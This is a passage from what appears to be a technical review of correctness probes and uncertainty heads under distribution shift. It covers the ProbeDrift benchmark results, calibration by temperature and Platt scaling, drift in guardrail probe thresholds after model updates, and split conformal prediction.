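Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in six of ten attempts and "Sydney" in four. A perfect P(IK) is 0.6 whichever answer the user receives, while a perfect answer score is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. P(IK) can help a system decide whether to look something up before answering, but it doesn't distinguish between answers the model has already written.

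### ProbeDrift

Published results conflict on how well these heads work on new data, partly because the tests differ. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and found no two papers that tested on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. Their evaluation, ProbeDrift, compares over 2,000 probes under the same conditions, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

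Every head in the main comparison trained on 1,800 responses. The test data consisted of three datasets whose answers average two words and three whose answers average 37 words. The training data came from one of five sources, which Stacey and colleagues order from most to least similar to the test data:

- the same dataset as the test
- nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarisation (leave-one-out)
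- one other dataset for the same task, such as medical questions when the test is trivia
- several datasets for a different task, such as news and dialogue summaries when the test is trivia
- one dataset for a different task, such as dialogue summaries alone.

The baseline was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. For example, a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. The baseline requires no training, so its performance can't depend on the training data. The table gives the PRR for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, graded with AlignScore.

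| Method | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Uncertainty head, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
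| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The best heads beat sequence probability by only 0.06 on familiar data, and every head in the table did worse than sequence probability under every shift. On Gemma-2-9B, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.64. SAPLMA scored only 0.58 even on familiar data. The one-layer uncertainty head scored 0.66 on familiar data but 0.34 or less under shift. Across both models, the only method that beat sequence probability under any shift combines it with a score based on Mahalanobis distance. In the leave-one-out test on Llama, this method scored 0.59 and sequence probability scored 0.57.

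The decline isn't steady. SAPLMA on the middle layer did worse after training on one other question-answering dataset than after training on summaries. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their five settings also differ in data variety, answer length and task difficulty, so the ordering is only rough.

The main results come from a single random seed, which makes individual entries in the table less reliable. In a smaller test with five seeds, SAPLMA's average PRR after training on another task was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the original seed. Stacey and colleagues also used the uncertainty heads to score whole responses, although the heads were designed to score individual claims, so the table is weak evidence against Shelmanov and colleagues' claim-level results.

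### Correctness information under shift

The activations still contain information about correctness after the shift. When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes could perform well. The relationship between activations and correctness had changed, which is concept shift for the head.

For example, suppose correct answers to trivia questions have a high first entry in φ(x), while good summaries have a low first entry and a high second one. A head that learned the trivia pattern would rank the summaries backwards, but a new head could rank them well from the same vectors. Something like this could explain the negative PRRs in the table.

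How much a head's performance drops on a new task depends on choices that barely matter on familiar data. Averaged over both models and three datasets, SAPLMA had a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data with the middle layer and 0.52 with the last. When it was trained on another task, its PRR was 0.25 with the middle layer and −0.05 with the last. Averaging the activations over the response gave 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 after training on another task, while using only the last token gave 0.57 and 0.09. A developer who compared these options only on familiar data would have little reason to choose the more robust one.

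The architecture of the head mattered less. With the same middle-layer vectors, the one-layer transformer from the uncertainty head reached 0.21 after training on another task, and a linear head trained by gradient descent reached 0.26, but one fitted with the exact least-squares formula reached only 0.05. Using four times as many training examples raised SAPLMA's PRR on Llama only from 0.30 to 0.32 in this setting.

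### Long answers and the choice of grader

For long answers from Llama, SAPLMA on the middle layer had a PRR of 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 under shift. The one-layer uncertainty head fell from 0.31 on familiar data to between −0.08 and 0.05 under shift. Sequence probability was no better than chance (−0.01). One likely reason is that it depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response has a sequence probability of 0.12 and a 37-token response has 0.02, whatever their quality.

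Stacey and colleagues also tested a probe for long answers that Obeso and colleagues had released in 2025. Obeso and colleagues had trained it on 10,000 examples with labels for individual names and facts, and had adjusted the language model during training. The probe's average PRR on long answers was −0.02, although this test too used one score per response.

Part of the problem is that there is no reliable way to grade long answers. Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on grades from an LLM judge, GPT-5, and tested it on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. When GPT-5 also graded the test answers, the PRR was 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 in the leave-one-out test and 0.46 after training on another task. When AlignScore graded the same answers, the figures were −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13. The head had learned to predict GPT-5's grades, which had little relation to AlignScore's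 on these answers.

One source of disagreement on PubMedQA is that the model sometimes answered just "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gave these answers low scores. In a small check of the graders, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of responses per dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, AlignScore's agreement with the researcher was 0.84 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.32 on news summaries. The judge's agreement on the summaries was higher, at 0.52, but the samples are too small to show a clear difference.

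For short answers, the graders mostly give the same grades, and the main result doesn't depend on AlignScore. Sequence probability still beat every head on Llama under every shift when answers were graded with ROUGE-L or exact string matching. SAPLMA's decline looked milder with the judge, from 0.68 with the most similar training data to 0.45 with the least similar.

### Backing off to sequence probability

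Stacey and colleagues propose a hybrid that relies on the head only near its training data. They compute the Mahalanobis distance of each response and its rank R among the distances of the training examples, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight on sequence probability is

w = min(R + 0.5, 1),

and the head gets the remaining 1 − w. Both scores first have to be converted into ranks, because their scales differ. A response with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from SAPLMA. Once a response is further out than half the training data, the head no longer counts.

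On short answers from Llama, the hybrid had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 in the leave-one-out test, better than either of its parts. Under the three other shifts it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, so in those cases it works by switching the head off. The gain isn't reliable even under the mildest shift, since on Gemma the hybrid scored 0.61, below the 0.64 of sequence probability.

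This remedy works only if the fallback score is good. For long answers it reduced SAPLMA's PRR on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20, because half or more of the weight went to a score that was close to chance. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores across four tasks and three older models. Uncertainty was strongly linked to unsupported statements in some settings and weakly in others, and the ranking of the scores changed considerably. A developer therefore has to test both the head and the fallback score on the intended task.

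### Frozen heads that kept an advantage

Other papers from 2026 report heads that still work after the data change. Liu and colleagues trained heads on questions that require combining several facts and tested them on three datasets of simpler questions. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.795 on the multi-fact questions and between 0.785 and 0.889 on the simpler ones. Their own detector, BEATRICE, combines hidden states with token probabilities, attention and measures of what each layer contributes. It scored 0.839 on the multi-fact questions and between 0.814 and 0.924 on the simpler ones.

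This shift is much milder than a change from summaries to trivia, because the model answers factual questions throughout. The grading also makes the task easier. Liu and colleagues graded each answer with three versions of an LLM judge's prompt and discarded it if the three grades differed, which probably removed many borderline cases.

How a correctness head compares with a baseline can also depend on whether the prompt includes relevant information. When the model answered TriviaQA questions from memory, semantic entropy computed from ten extra answers had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.874 for BEATRICE. This agrees with Stacey and colleagues' result that a score based on the model's outputs is hard to beat on short trivia answers. When the prompt included a passage with relevant information, semantic entropy scored 0.836 and BEATRICE 0.930. On Natural Questions with a passage, semantic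 entropy scored 0.561 and BEATRICE 0.896.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used an artificial task in which the prompt assigns a job to each of eight entities, for example "nurse: paint", continues with random text, and then asks for one entity's job. A linear probe predicts the right job from the model's activations. The correctness score is the probe's confidence in its prediction, made negative if the model gives a different answer. For example, when the probe is 70% confident in "paint", the score is 0.7 if the model answers "paint" and −0.7 if it answers "drive".

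Ravulapalli and colleagues then changed the words, the distracting text or the amount of interference, without retraining the probe. The probe's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was on average 0.10 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest scores. The probe did better for all six models under each change. However, each change alters only one feature of a very regular task, and the confidence measure is a relatively weak baseline. On unshifted data, the probe's advantage was 0.079 over this baseline but only 0.025 over the entropy of the model's answer distribution, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078.

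The type of shift also mattered in tests on computer code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked models whether a program was correct and trained heads to predict when to trust the verdict. Their most robust head for the model Qwen3-Coder-30B doesn't use the whole vector. It uses a small subspace that controls the verdict, which they found by copying part of the activations h(s) for one program into the activations h(b) for another:

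h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b)).

The columns of R span the subspace, and training adjusts R until the model's verdict on b changes to its verdict on s. A logistic regression on Rᵀh then computes the score. This head's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the model's confidence in its verdict without a shift, and 0.09 higher when the programming language changed between training and testing. The head did not consistently keep this advantage on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. No head for verdicts transferred reliably between the benchmarks of programming puzzles and practical tasks, in either direction.

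These results suggest that a frozen head can still work with new wording, a new programming language or simpler questions of the same kind, but seldom works on a new task. The heads also seem to work best where the model's own output probabilities predict correctness poorly.

### Difficulty and other shortcuts

A head can predict correctness well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and nine work, then writes ten for a hard problem and one works. A head that outputs 1 for every program on the easy problem and 0 for every program on the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty programs. Within each problem its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone choose between programs for the same problem.

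Campos and colleagues found that heads predicting whether a program is correct transferred better between benchmarks than the heads for verdicts, largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were limited in how well they could rank programs for the same problem. Reporting AUROC within each problem as well as overall helps distinguish these two abilities.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) depends on what a particular model has learned. They took two models of the same size with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions only B answered correctly. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did. The heads therefore contain some information about the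 individual model, but the differences are only five to seven percentage points.

In a second test, they fine-tuned both models to predict which questions A could answer. The AUROC was 0.863 whether they started from A or from B. Starting from B did help when predicting which questions B could answer, raising the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.872. Most of what these heads learned therefore seems to be about the questions, and would apply to any similar model.

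Probes can also use question format as a shortcut. One semantic entropy probe scored very highly on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, even when it used early layers. Kossen and colleagues think it was detecting yes–no questions, which allow few different answers and so have low entropy.

Adding information to the prompt is a useful test for such shortcuts. Kossen and colleagues added passages containing the answers to trivia questions, which raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78%. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy fell accordingly, although its training had included no such passages. Similarly, P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant article. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems, hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK), which suggests that the head doesn't respond to just any extra text. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised P(IK),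 though less than good hints did.

Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone. Liu and colleagues found that text classifiers scored within a few points of BEATRICE on familiar questions, so surface patterns may account for much of its accuracy there. The text classifiers fell much further behind on the hardest unfamiliar datasets, which is better evidence that the activations help.

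Heads that judge statements can also depend on a sentence's surface form. Stacey and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes failed on statements containing negations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retrains SAPLMA, applies it to transformed versions of the same statements, and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Even a head that avoids all these problems learns from labels supplied by people or other models. Kadavath and colleagues note that their analysis can't separate the truth from what humans say.

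### Decodable information the model may not use

A successful head shows that φ(x) contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two entries of φ(x) are each 0 or 1, and an answer is right exactly when they differ. A head with a hidden layer can learn to compare them even if no later part of the model does. A linear head can't make this comparison, so its success shows that the information is available in a simpler form. Later layers may still not use it.

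Ravulapalli and colleagues measured such a gap in their task with entities and jobs. On questions that the models got wrong, the probe still found the right job about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight jobs in the prompt at random. To check that the probe wasn't just picking a recent word, they kept the list of jobs fixed and changed only which entity the question asked about. In most models, the probe's answer usually changed to match. The information was therefore present in many of the cases where the model answered incorrectly.

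The probe's confidence alone was a poor measure of correctness, no better than the model's own confidence, because the probe may be confident in the right job when the model outputs a different one. Only comparing the probe's output with the model's helped to tell whether the model was right.

Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the activations. When the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the activations towards the average for the probe's answer and away from the average for the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Shifts of the same size in a random direction corrected at most 18% of the errors in any model. But the method also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. In one model, even shifting towards the known correct answer corrected only 18% of the errors, so the later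 layers apparently depended little on the activations at that point.

Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which such interventions failed to correct errors that a probe had detected, and don't claim that their result extends beyond this task. A successful intervention isn't conclusive either because, as Campos and colleagues point out, changing a subspace can affect the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

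Liu and colleagues note that a model can correctly answer a question that combines several facts while getting the intermediate steps wrong. A head trained on final answers can therefore give a high score to flawed reasoning.

### Use in working systems

Citing two other papers, Campos and colleagues write that developers already deploy probes on hidden states as first-stage monitors. Such a monitor scores every output with little compute and sends suspicious ones to a slower check, such as running a program's tests. The remark is about probes in general and includes no error rates for correctness heads in use.

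Liu and colleagues demonstrate a similar arrangement for deciding when to look up information. One head scores the model's answer from memory, and a low score triggers a search. A second head scores the model's answer after it reads the retrieved text, and this score determines whether to accept the answer or search again. Both heads must work on the questions users ask, and the second must also work on whatever text the search returns. The detectors ranked in the same order when Liu and colleagues replaced the datasets' own passages with text from a real search system.

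Some released models, such as the Persian medical models in *Gaokerena*, come with heads attached. The *Gaokerena* developers describe their models as research artifacts that do not perform well enough for direct clinical use. To find out whether such a head outperforms sequence probability on their own users' questions, adopters would need graded answers to those questions, and they would have to repeat the test after each update of the language model.

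## Calibration of a head and how it drifts

A reviewer with time to check only ten answers needs a head that ranks the worst ones first. A hospital that sends every X-ray with an error risk above 5% to a second radiologist also needs the head's probabilities to be correct. Developers can usually correct the probabilities by fitting a one- or two-parameter formula to a small labelled sample. The correction doesn't improve the ranking, and it can stop working when the inputs change or someone updates the backbone.

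### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and variance scaling

A classifier computes a score z_k for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by the same positive number T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled cases. Fitting T on the training cases would leave the network overconfident, as with variance heads. If there are two classes and their scores are 4 points apart, the higher-scoring class has a probability of 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. Changing T doesn't change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

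Platt scaling has two parameters, a and b. If a head outputs the probability p, the corrected probability is

p̂ = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and σ is the inverse of the logit. With b = 0 and a = 1/T, this is temperature scaling for two classes. The offset b can also correct a change in prevalence. For example, the correction for the earlier rise in pneumonia prevalence from 10% to 30% adds 1.35 to the logit. Platt scaling can do this with a = 1 and b = 1.35, whereas temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5 for every T.

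For regression, a head can be calibrated by multiplying every predicted standard deviation s_i by a single factor α. If e_i is the error on held-out case i, the log loss of a normal distribution is, apart from a constant, the average of log(α s_i) + e_i²/(2α² s_i²). This loss is lowest when α² is the average of (e_i/s_i)². Beck and colleagues used this α for their committees of heads.

### Why rescaling keeps the ranking

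A strictly increasing correction preserves the ranking of scores, so someone who accepts the most confident 80% of answers accepts the same answers before and after it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the probabilities that seven language models reported. Calibration error fell for every model, by a factor of 1.3 to 10.9, while AUROC changed by at most 0.003. AUROC probably changed only because the researchers fitted separate corrections for different domains and parts of the data.

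With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one image has scores (3, 2, −10) and another has (2, 0, 0). With T = 1, their highest class probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, but with T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.58. Rabanser and Papernot cite studies in which this reordering improved the ranking a little, but argue that the effect is inherently limited.

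Separate corrections for different groups can change the ranking more. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested heads trained on English problems to predict a language model's success in nine other languages. The heads still ranked problems usefully, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. If a score of 0.7 means 80% success in one language and 50% in another, no single correction is right for both. Correcting each language separately can fix this, and it moves the first language's problems with that score ahead of the second's. Multicalibration extends this idea to many overlapping groups.

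### The gap to an ideal abstaining classifier

A classifier that can abstain gives answers only for the inputs on which it is most confident. Rabanser and Papernot compare it with an ideal classifier that has the same overall accuracy a but rejects its wrong answers first. When the ideal classifier answers a share c of the inputs, its accuracy is 1 if c ≤ a and a/c if c is larger. The gap between the two classifiers is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same c.

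For the ten answers used earlier to explain AUROC, a is 0.6. Five of the six most confident answers are right, so the gap at c = 0.6 is 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. At c = 0.8, the classifier has rejected two wrong answers and its accuracy is 6/8, so the gap is zero.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + (optimisation and shift).

The noise term is the error that no classifier could avoid, and the approximation term is the extra error from giving worse answers than the best classifier would. The sampling term covers chance variation in a finite test set, and the last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Let η(x) be the probability that the network's answer to x is right. The ranking term is the average η over the fraction c of inputs with the highest η, minus the average η over the inputs the network accepts.

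Their formula for the approximation term is faulty, though. Suppose a network answers "pneumonia" for every patient, and each patient has it with probability 0.4. At c = 0.4 the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. The noise term is 0.4, and the ranking term is zero because all the answers are equally likely to be right. Their approximation term is also zero, so the bound is only 0.4, which is smaller than the gap. Defining the approximation term as the probability of the best answer minus that of the given answer makes it 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which raises the bound to 0.6.

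The result about calibration doesn't depend on this term. A strictly increasing correction doesn't change which inputs are accepted, so the whole gap stays the same. Corrections that merge scores can widen the gap. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, so the choice among the tied inputs becomes random.

In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but barely changed the gap. Deep ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging the networks' predictions reorders the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend correctness heads that take the representation as input, since these can give different scores to two inputs on which the task head is equally confident.

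### Temperatures fitted on clean images

A temperature is a single number applied to all inputs, so it can't correct the confidence on some inputs without changing it on the rest. Suppose a two-class head has 0.9 confidence on every image and is right 90% of the time on images from the old scanner but 60% of the time on images from a new one. Setting T = 5.4 lowers the confidence to 0.6, which is correct for the new scanner but much too low for the old one. If accuracy on the new scanner were 40%, no temperature could lower the confidence enough, because the predicted class always keeps a probability of at least 0.5.

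Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on 16 frozen backbones. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random features. For each of four image collections, they trained a linear head, fitted a temperature on 400 clean images, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

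On clean images, the satellite models had an average accuracy of 0.847 and an ECE of 0.034, and the photograph models had 0.839 and 0.038. At the middle cloud level, accuracy averaged over all 16 backbones fell to 0.34. ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite models and 0.241 for the photograph models, and was slightly higher with temperature scaling, at 0.403 and 0.251. Nearly all the heads were overconfident. At the highest level, clouds cover the whole image, so an accuracy of 0.15 may be unavoidable, but a calibrated head would have low confidence on those images.

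A likely reason that temperature scaling fails under distribution shift is that a head that is well calibrated on clean data gets a temperature close to 1, which barely changes its outputs. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports this for 15 frozen models on images of blood cells. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.004 on images from the original source and 0.348 on images from other scanners. The temperature fitted on the original images was about 1, and applying it lowered the ECE on images from other scanners only to 0.315.

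Lehmann and colleagues found that more elaborate heads helped only partly. They call one a deep ensemble, although its five linear heads share one frozen backbone. It lowered ECE somewhat at the middle cloud level, but for one satellite model it raised ECE by 0.027 at the highest cloud level. A Gaussian-process head roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, but its ECE on clean images was three times that of the linear head (0.108 against 0.036).

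The ranking of predictions by confidence also got worse. The gap to the ideal abstaining classifier, averaged over all values of c, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle cloud level and 0.201 at the highest. Rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions eventually stopped improving accuracy. Under corruption, the satellite models' representations changed less than those of the photograph models, and the satellite models' heads made more confident errors. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the heads stay confident because their input hardly changes, but call the evidence correlational. One satellite model had stable representations but was the least overconfident of all. The corruptions are also synthetic, so real clouds and sensors might have different effects.

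Milder changes can also harm the ranking. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), heads were trained to predict whether answers to textbook-style medical questions were correct. Their AUROC fell by 0.095 on average when the text was in a different style.

### A frozen guardrail after a backbone update

The inputs can also stay the same while the backbone changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear heads that flag harmful prompts to a language model. For each of 18 combinations of an update and a dataset, they set the head's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version and kept the head and threshold.

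The worst case was an update from a base version of Mistral-7B to one trained to follow instructions, where the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 combinations.

This can happen when all the scores shift by the same amount. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the score of every prompt, harmless or harmful, the same threshold flags 15% of the harmless ones. The order of the prompts doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

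The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine combinations in Shire and Kim's first group, nearly all of which were updates from a base model to an instruction-following one. Their second group had nine later updates, mostly between models that already followed instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in another, where the share of harmful prompts flagged also fell, from 74% to 37%, while AUROC stayed at about 0.97. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

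Drift also seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and on safety data. Averaged over layers, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.5 after general fine-tuning and between 5 and 10 after fine-tuning on one of the safety datasets. They ran each kind of fine-tuning once on one model, so other models may respond differently.

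Shifts in the mean don't explain all the changes in the false-positive rate, because updates can also spread the scores out. A model that used the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores matched the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests at different layers. Among the 22 tests in which the rate had clearly moved, it matched 77%, compared with 41% for a model that used only the mean. Both models take the mean from the same prompts whose false-positive rate they explain, so these figures don't measure how well they would predict new changes.

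Updating a model can change how well a confidence score ranks its answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well scores computed from a language model's outputs, rather than by trained heads, identified bad answers before and after fine-tuning. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of the average token probability rose from 0.06 to 0.35, while that of another score fell from 0.09 to −0.24, which is worse than random ranking.

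### Repairs without new labels

Developers can detect a change in the guardrail's false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many reach the threshold. In 156 tests at different layers, this method detected 94% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and raised no false alarm in 89% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

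The same stored harmless prompts can be used to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 of them and set the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. On other harmless prompts, the false-positive rate was then between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, averaged over repeated splits of the data. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection, however. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, the head flagged 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to come from the same population as the harmless prompts that users send.

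Another repair resets the threshold on unlabelled traffic so that the head flags the same share of prompts as before. This works while the proportion of harmful prompts stays constant. When that proportion rose from 1% to 5%, the new threshold was too high, and the head caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. The method uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish an increase in harmful prompts from an update that raised the scores of harmless ones.

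Mapping the new representations back to the old ones before applying the head kept AUROC high. But with an ordinary linear map, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

### Two updates with identical scores

No formula that uses only unlabelled scores can give correct probabilities after every update. Suppose a correctness head gives half of a model's answers a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, and both are calibrated. After an update, the head gives 0.9 and 0.6. The model may be as accurate as before, with only the scores having drifted, so that they should be corrected back to 0.8 and 0.4, or it may have improved, so that the new scores are right and need no correction.

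The unlabelled scores are identical in both situations, so any formula that uses only them produces the same correction in both. For the answers that score 0.6, its output must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them, however many unlabelled answers it uses. Shire and Kim attribute a general result of this kind to *Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous 2026 paper under review, which also proposes re-centring the scores when an update has shifted them all equally.

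Stored harmless prompts avoid the problem because they are labelled, and their labels don't depend on which model receives the prompt. A correctness head needs new labels when the model is updated, because the updated model writes different answers that someone has to grade.

Correcting probabilities without labels therefore requires an assumption about what has changed. If only the class proportions have changed, developers can estimate the new ones iteratively. They use Bayes' rule to adjust each prediction for the current estimate, then average the adjusted predictions to get the next estimate. In tests of text classifiers under such a shift, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that a form of temperature scaling followed by this procedure gave the lowest calibration error for most systems. Under covariate shift, developers can instead give more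 weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new inputs. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, this also requires every kind of new input to occur in the old data.

Post-training often makes language models overconfident. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes methods that calibrate the post-trained model by comparing it with the pretrained one. These methods need the pretrained model's outputs as well as the new scores, and they assume that the pretrained model is well calibrated.

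### What a small labelled sample can restore

A few labels from the new setting can distinguish the two updates above, because they show how many of the answers that score 0.6 are right. In the blood cell experiments, fitting a temperature on 32 labelled images from a new scanner brought ECE to within 0.02 of the value achieved by fitting on all the new labels. So few images can be enough because temperature scaling fits only one number.

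Setting a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases requires a large calibration set. Even with 1,000 harmless cases, only about ten lie above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate varies around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

Labels can also correct a threshold that no longer suits the new base rate. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a head on frozen models to predict whether a video had shown enough evidence to answer a question. On an external benchmark, the head's ECE was 0.81. Choosing a new threshold with the benchmark's labels raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%. Temperature scaling could not have produced this gain, because it never moves a prediction across a fixed threshold of 0.5.

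The gain may be less impressive than it looks, since the two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%. This would happen if the head gave nearly every video one answer at the old threshold and the opposite answer at the new one. Refitting with new labels slightly reduced accuracy where the base rate had not changed.

*Baszta* (2026), a classifier of harmful Polish text, illustrates the difference between fitting on old and new labels. Its developers tested it on texts from a new source and measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged. Platt scaling fitted on the old data raised F1 only from 0.18 to 0.22. Separate thresholds for each category of harm, fitted on the new test set, gave 0.60, which is optimistic because the same texts were used for fitting and testing. The developers then fitted temperatures and thresholds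 on 172 labelled texts and tested them on 348 others. They credit temperature scaling with the improvement, but the thresholds alone could have produced it, because dividing a category's scores by a temperature doesn't change their order.

If the ranking is no better than chance in the new setting, the best correction gives every case the average success rate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) because both penalise such uninformative predictions, whereas ECE doesn't.

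Restoring the ranking requires refitting the head. In Shire and Kim's experiments, a new head had nearly the same AUROC as the frozen one, so refitting gained little. In ProbeDrift, where the task changed, there was much more ranking performance to recover, and heads trained on the new tasks could perform well. Refitting requires far more labelled cases than fitting one temperature, because it estimates a weight for each of the thousands of entries in φ(x). It works only if the representation still separates good outputs from bad ones.

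## Coverage guarantees built on a head's output

Conformal prediction uses labelled held-out cases to turn a head's output into an interval or a set of answers that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. This guarantee holds for any head, however inaccurate, and any distribution of outcomes, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Recalibration makes a head's probabilities roughly right but gives no guarantee for new cases. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s.

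### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the usual version for trained networks, needs a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training. For example, a network might predict how long patients stay in hospital, with a calibration set of 99 patients and a target coverage of 90%.

1. Compute a score for each calibration patient that is large when the prediction is bad. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |y − μ(x)|.
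2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, output every value of y whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, this is the interval μ(x) ± q.

If the 90th smallest error is 3.2 days and the network predicts five days for a new patient, the interval runs from 1.8 to 8.2 days.

The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 patients could have arrived is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9. It is among the 90 smallest exactly when it is below q, the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores, and it is below q exactly when the interval contains the true length of stay.

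With n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) explain in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. If k is larger than n, the interval must be infinite, so a finite interval at a 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases.

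This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A hospital whose 99 patients happened to have small errors gets a q that is too low. Across sets of 99 patients, coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999 patients, the standard deviation is about one point.

For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. If q is 0.8, the output set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. Ana's set contains both "pneumonia" and "healthy", because both have a probability of 0.5, while Ben's contains only "pneumonia". Carla's set also contains only "pneumonia", which is the wrong diagnosis. The guarantee allows such errors in up to 10% of cases and doesn't help the staff identify them.

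### Scores from variance and quantile heads

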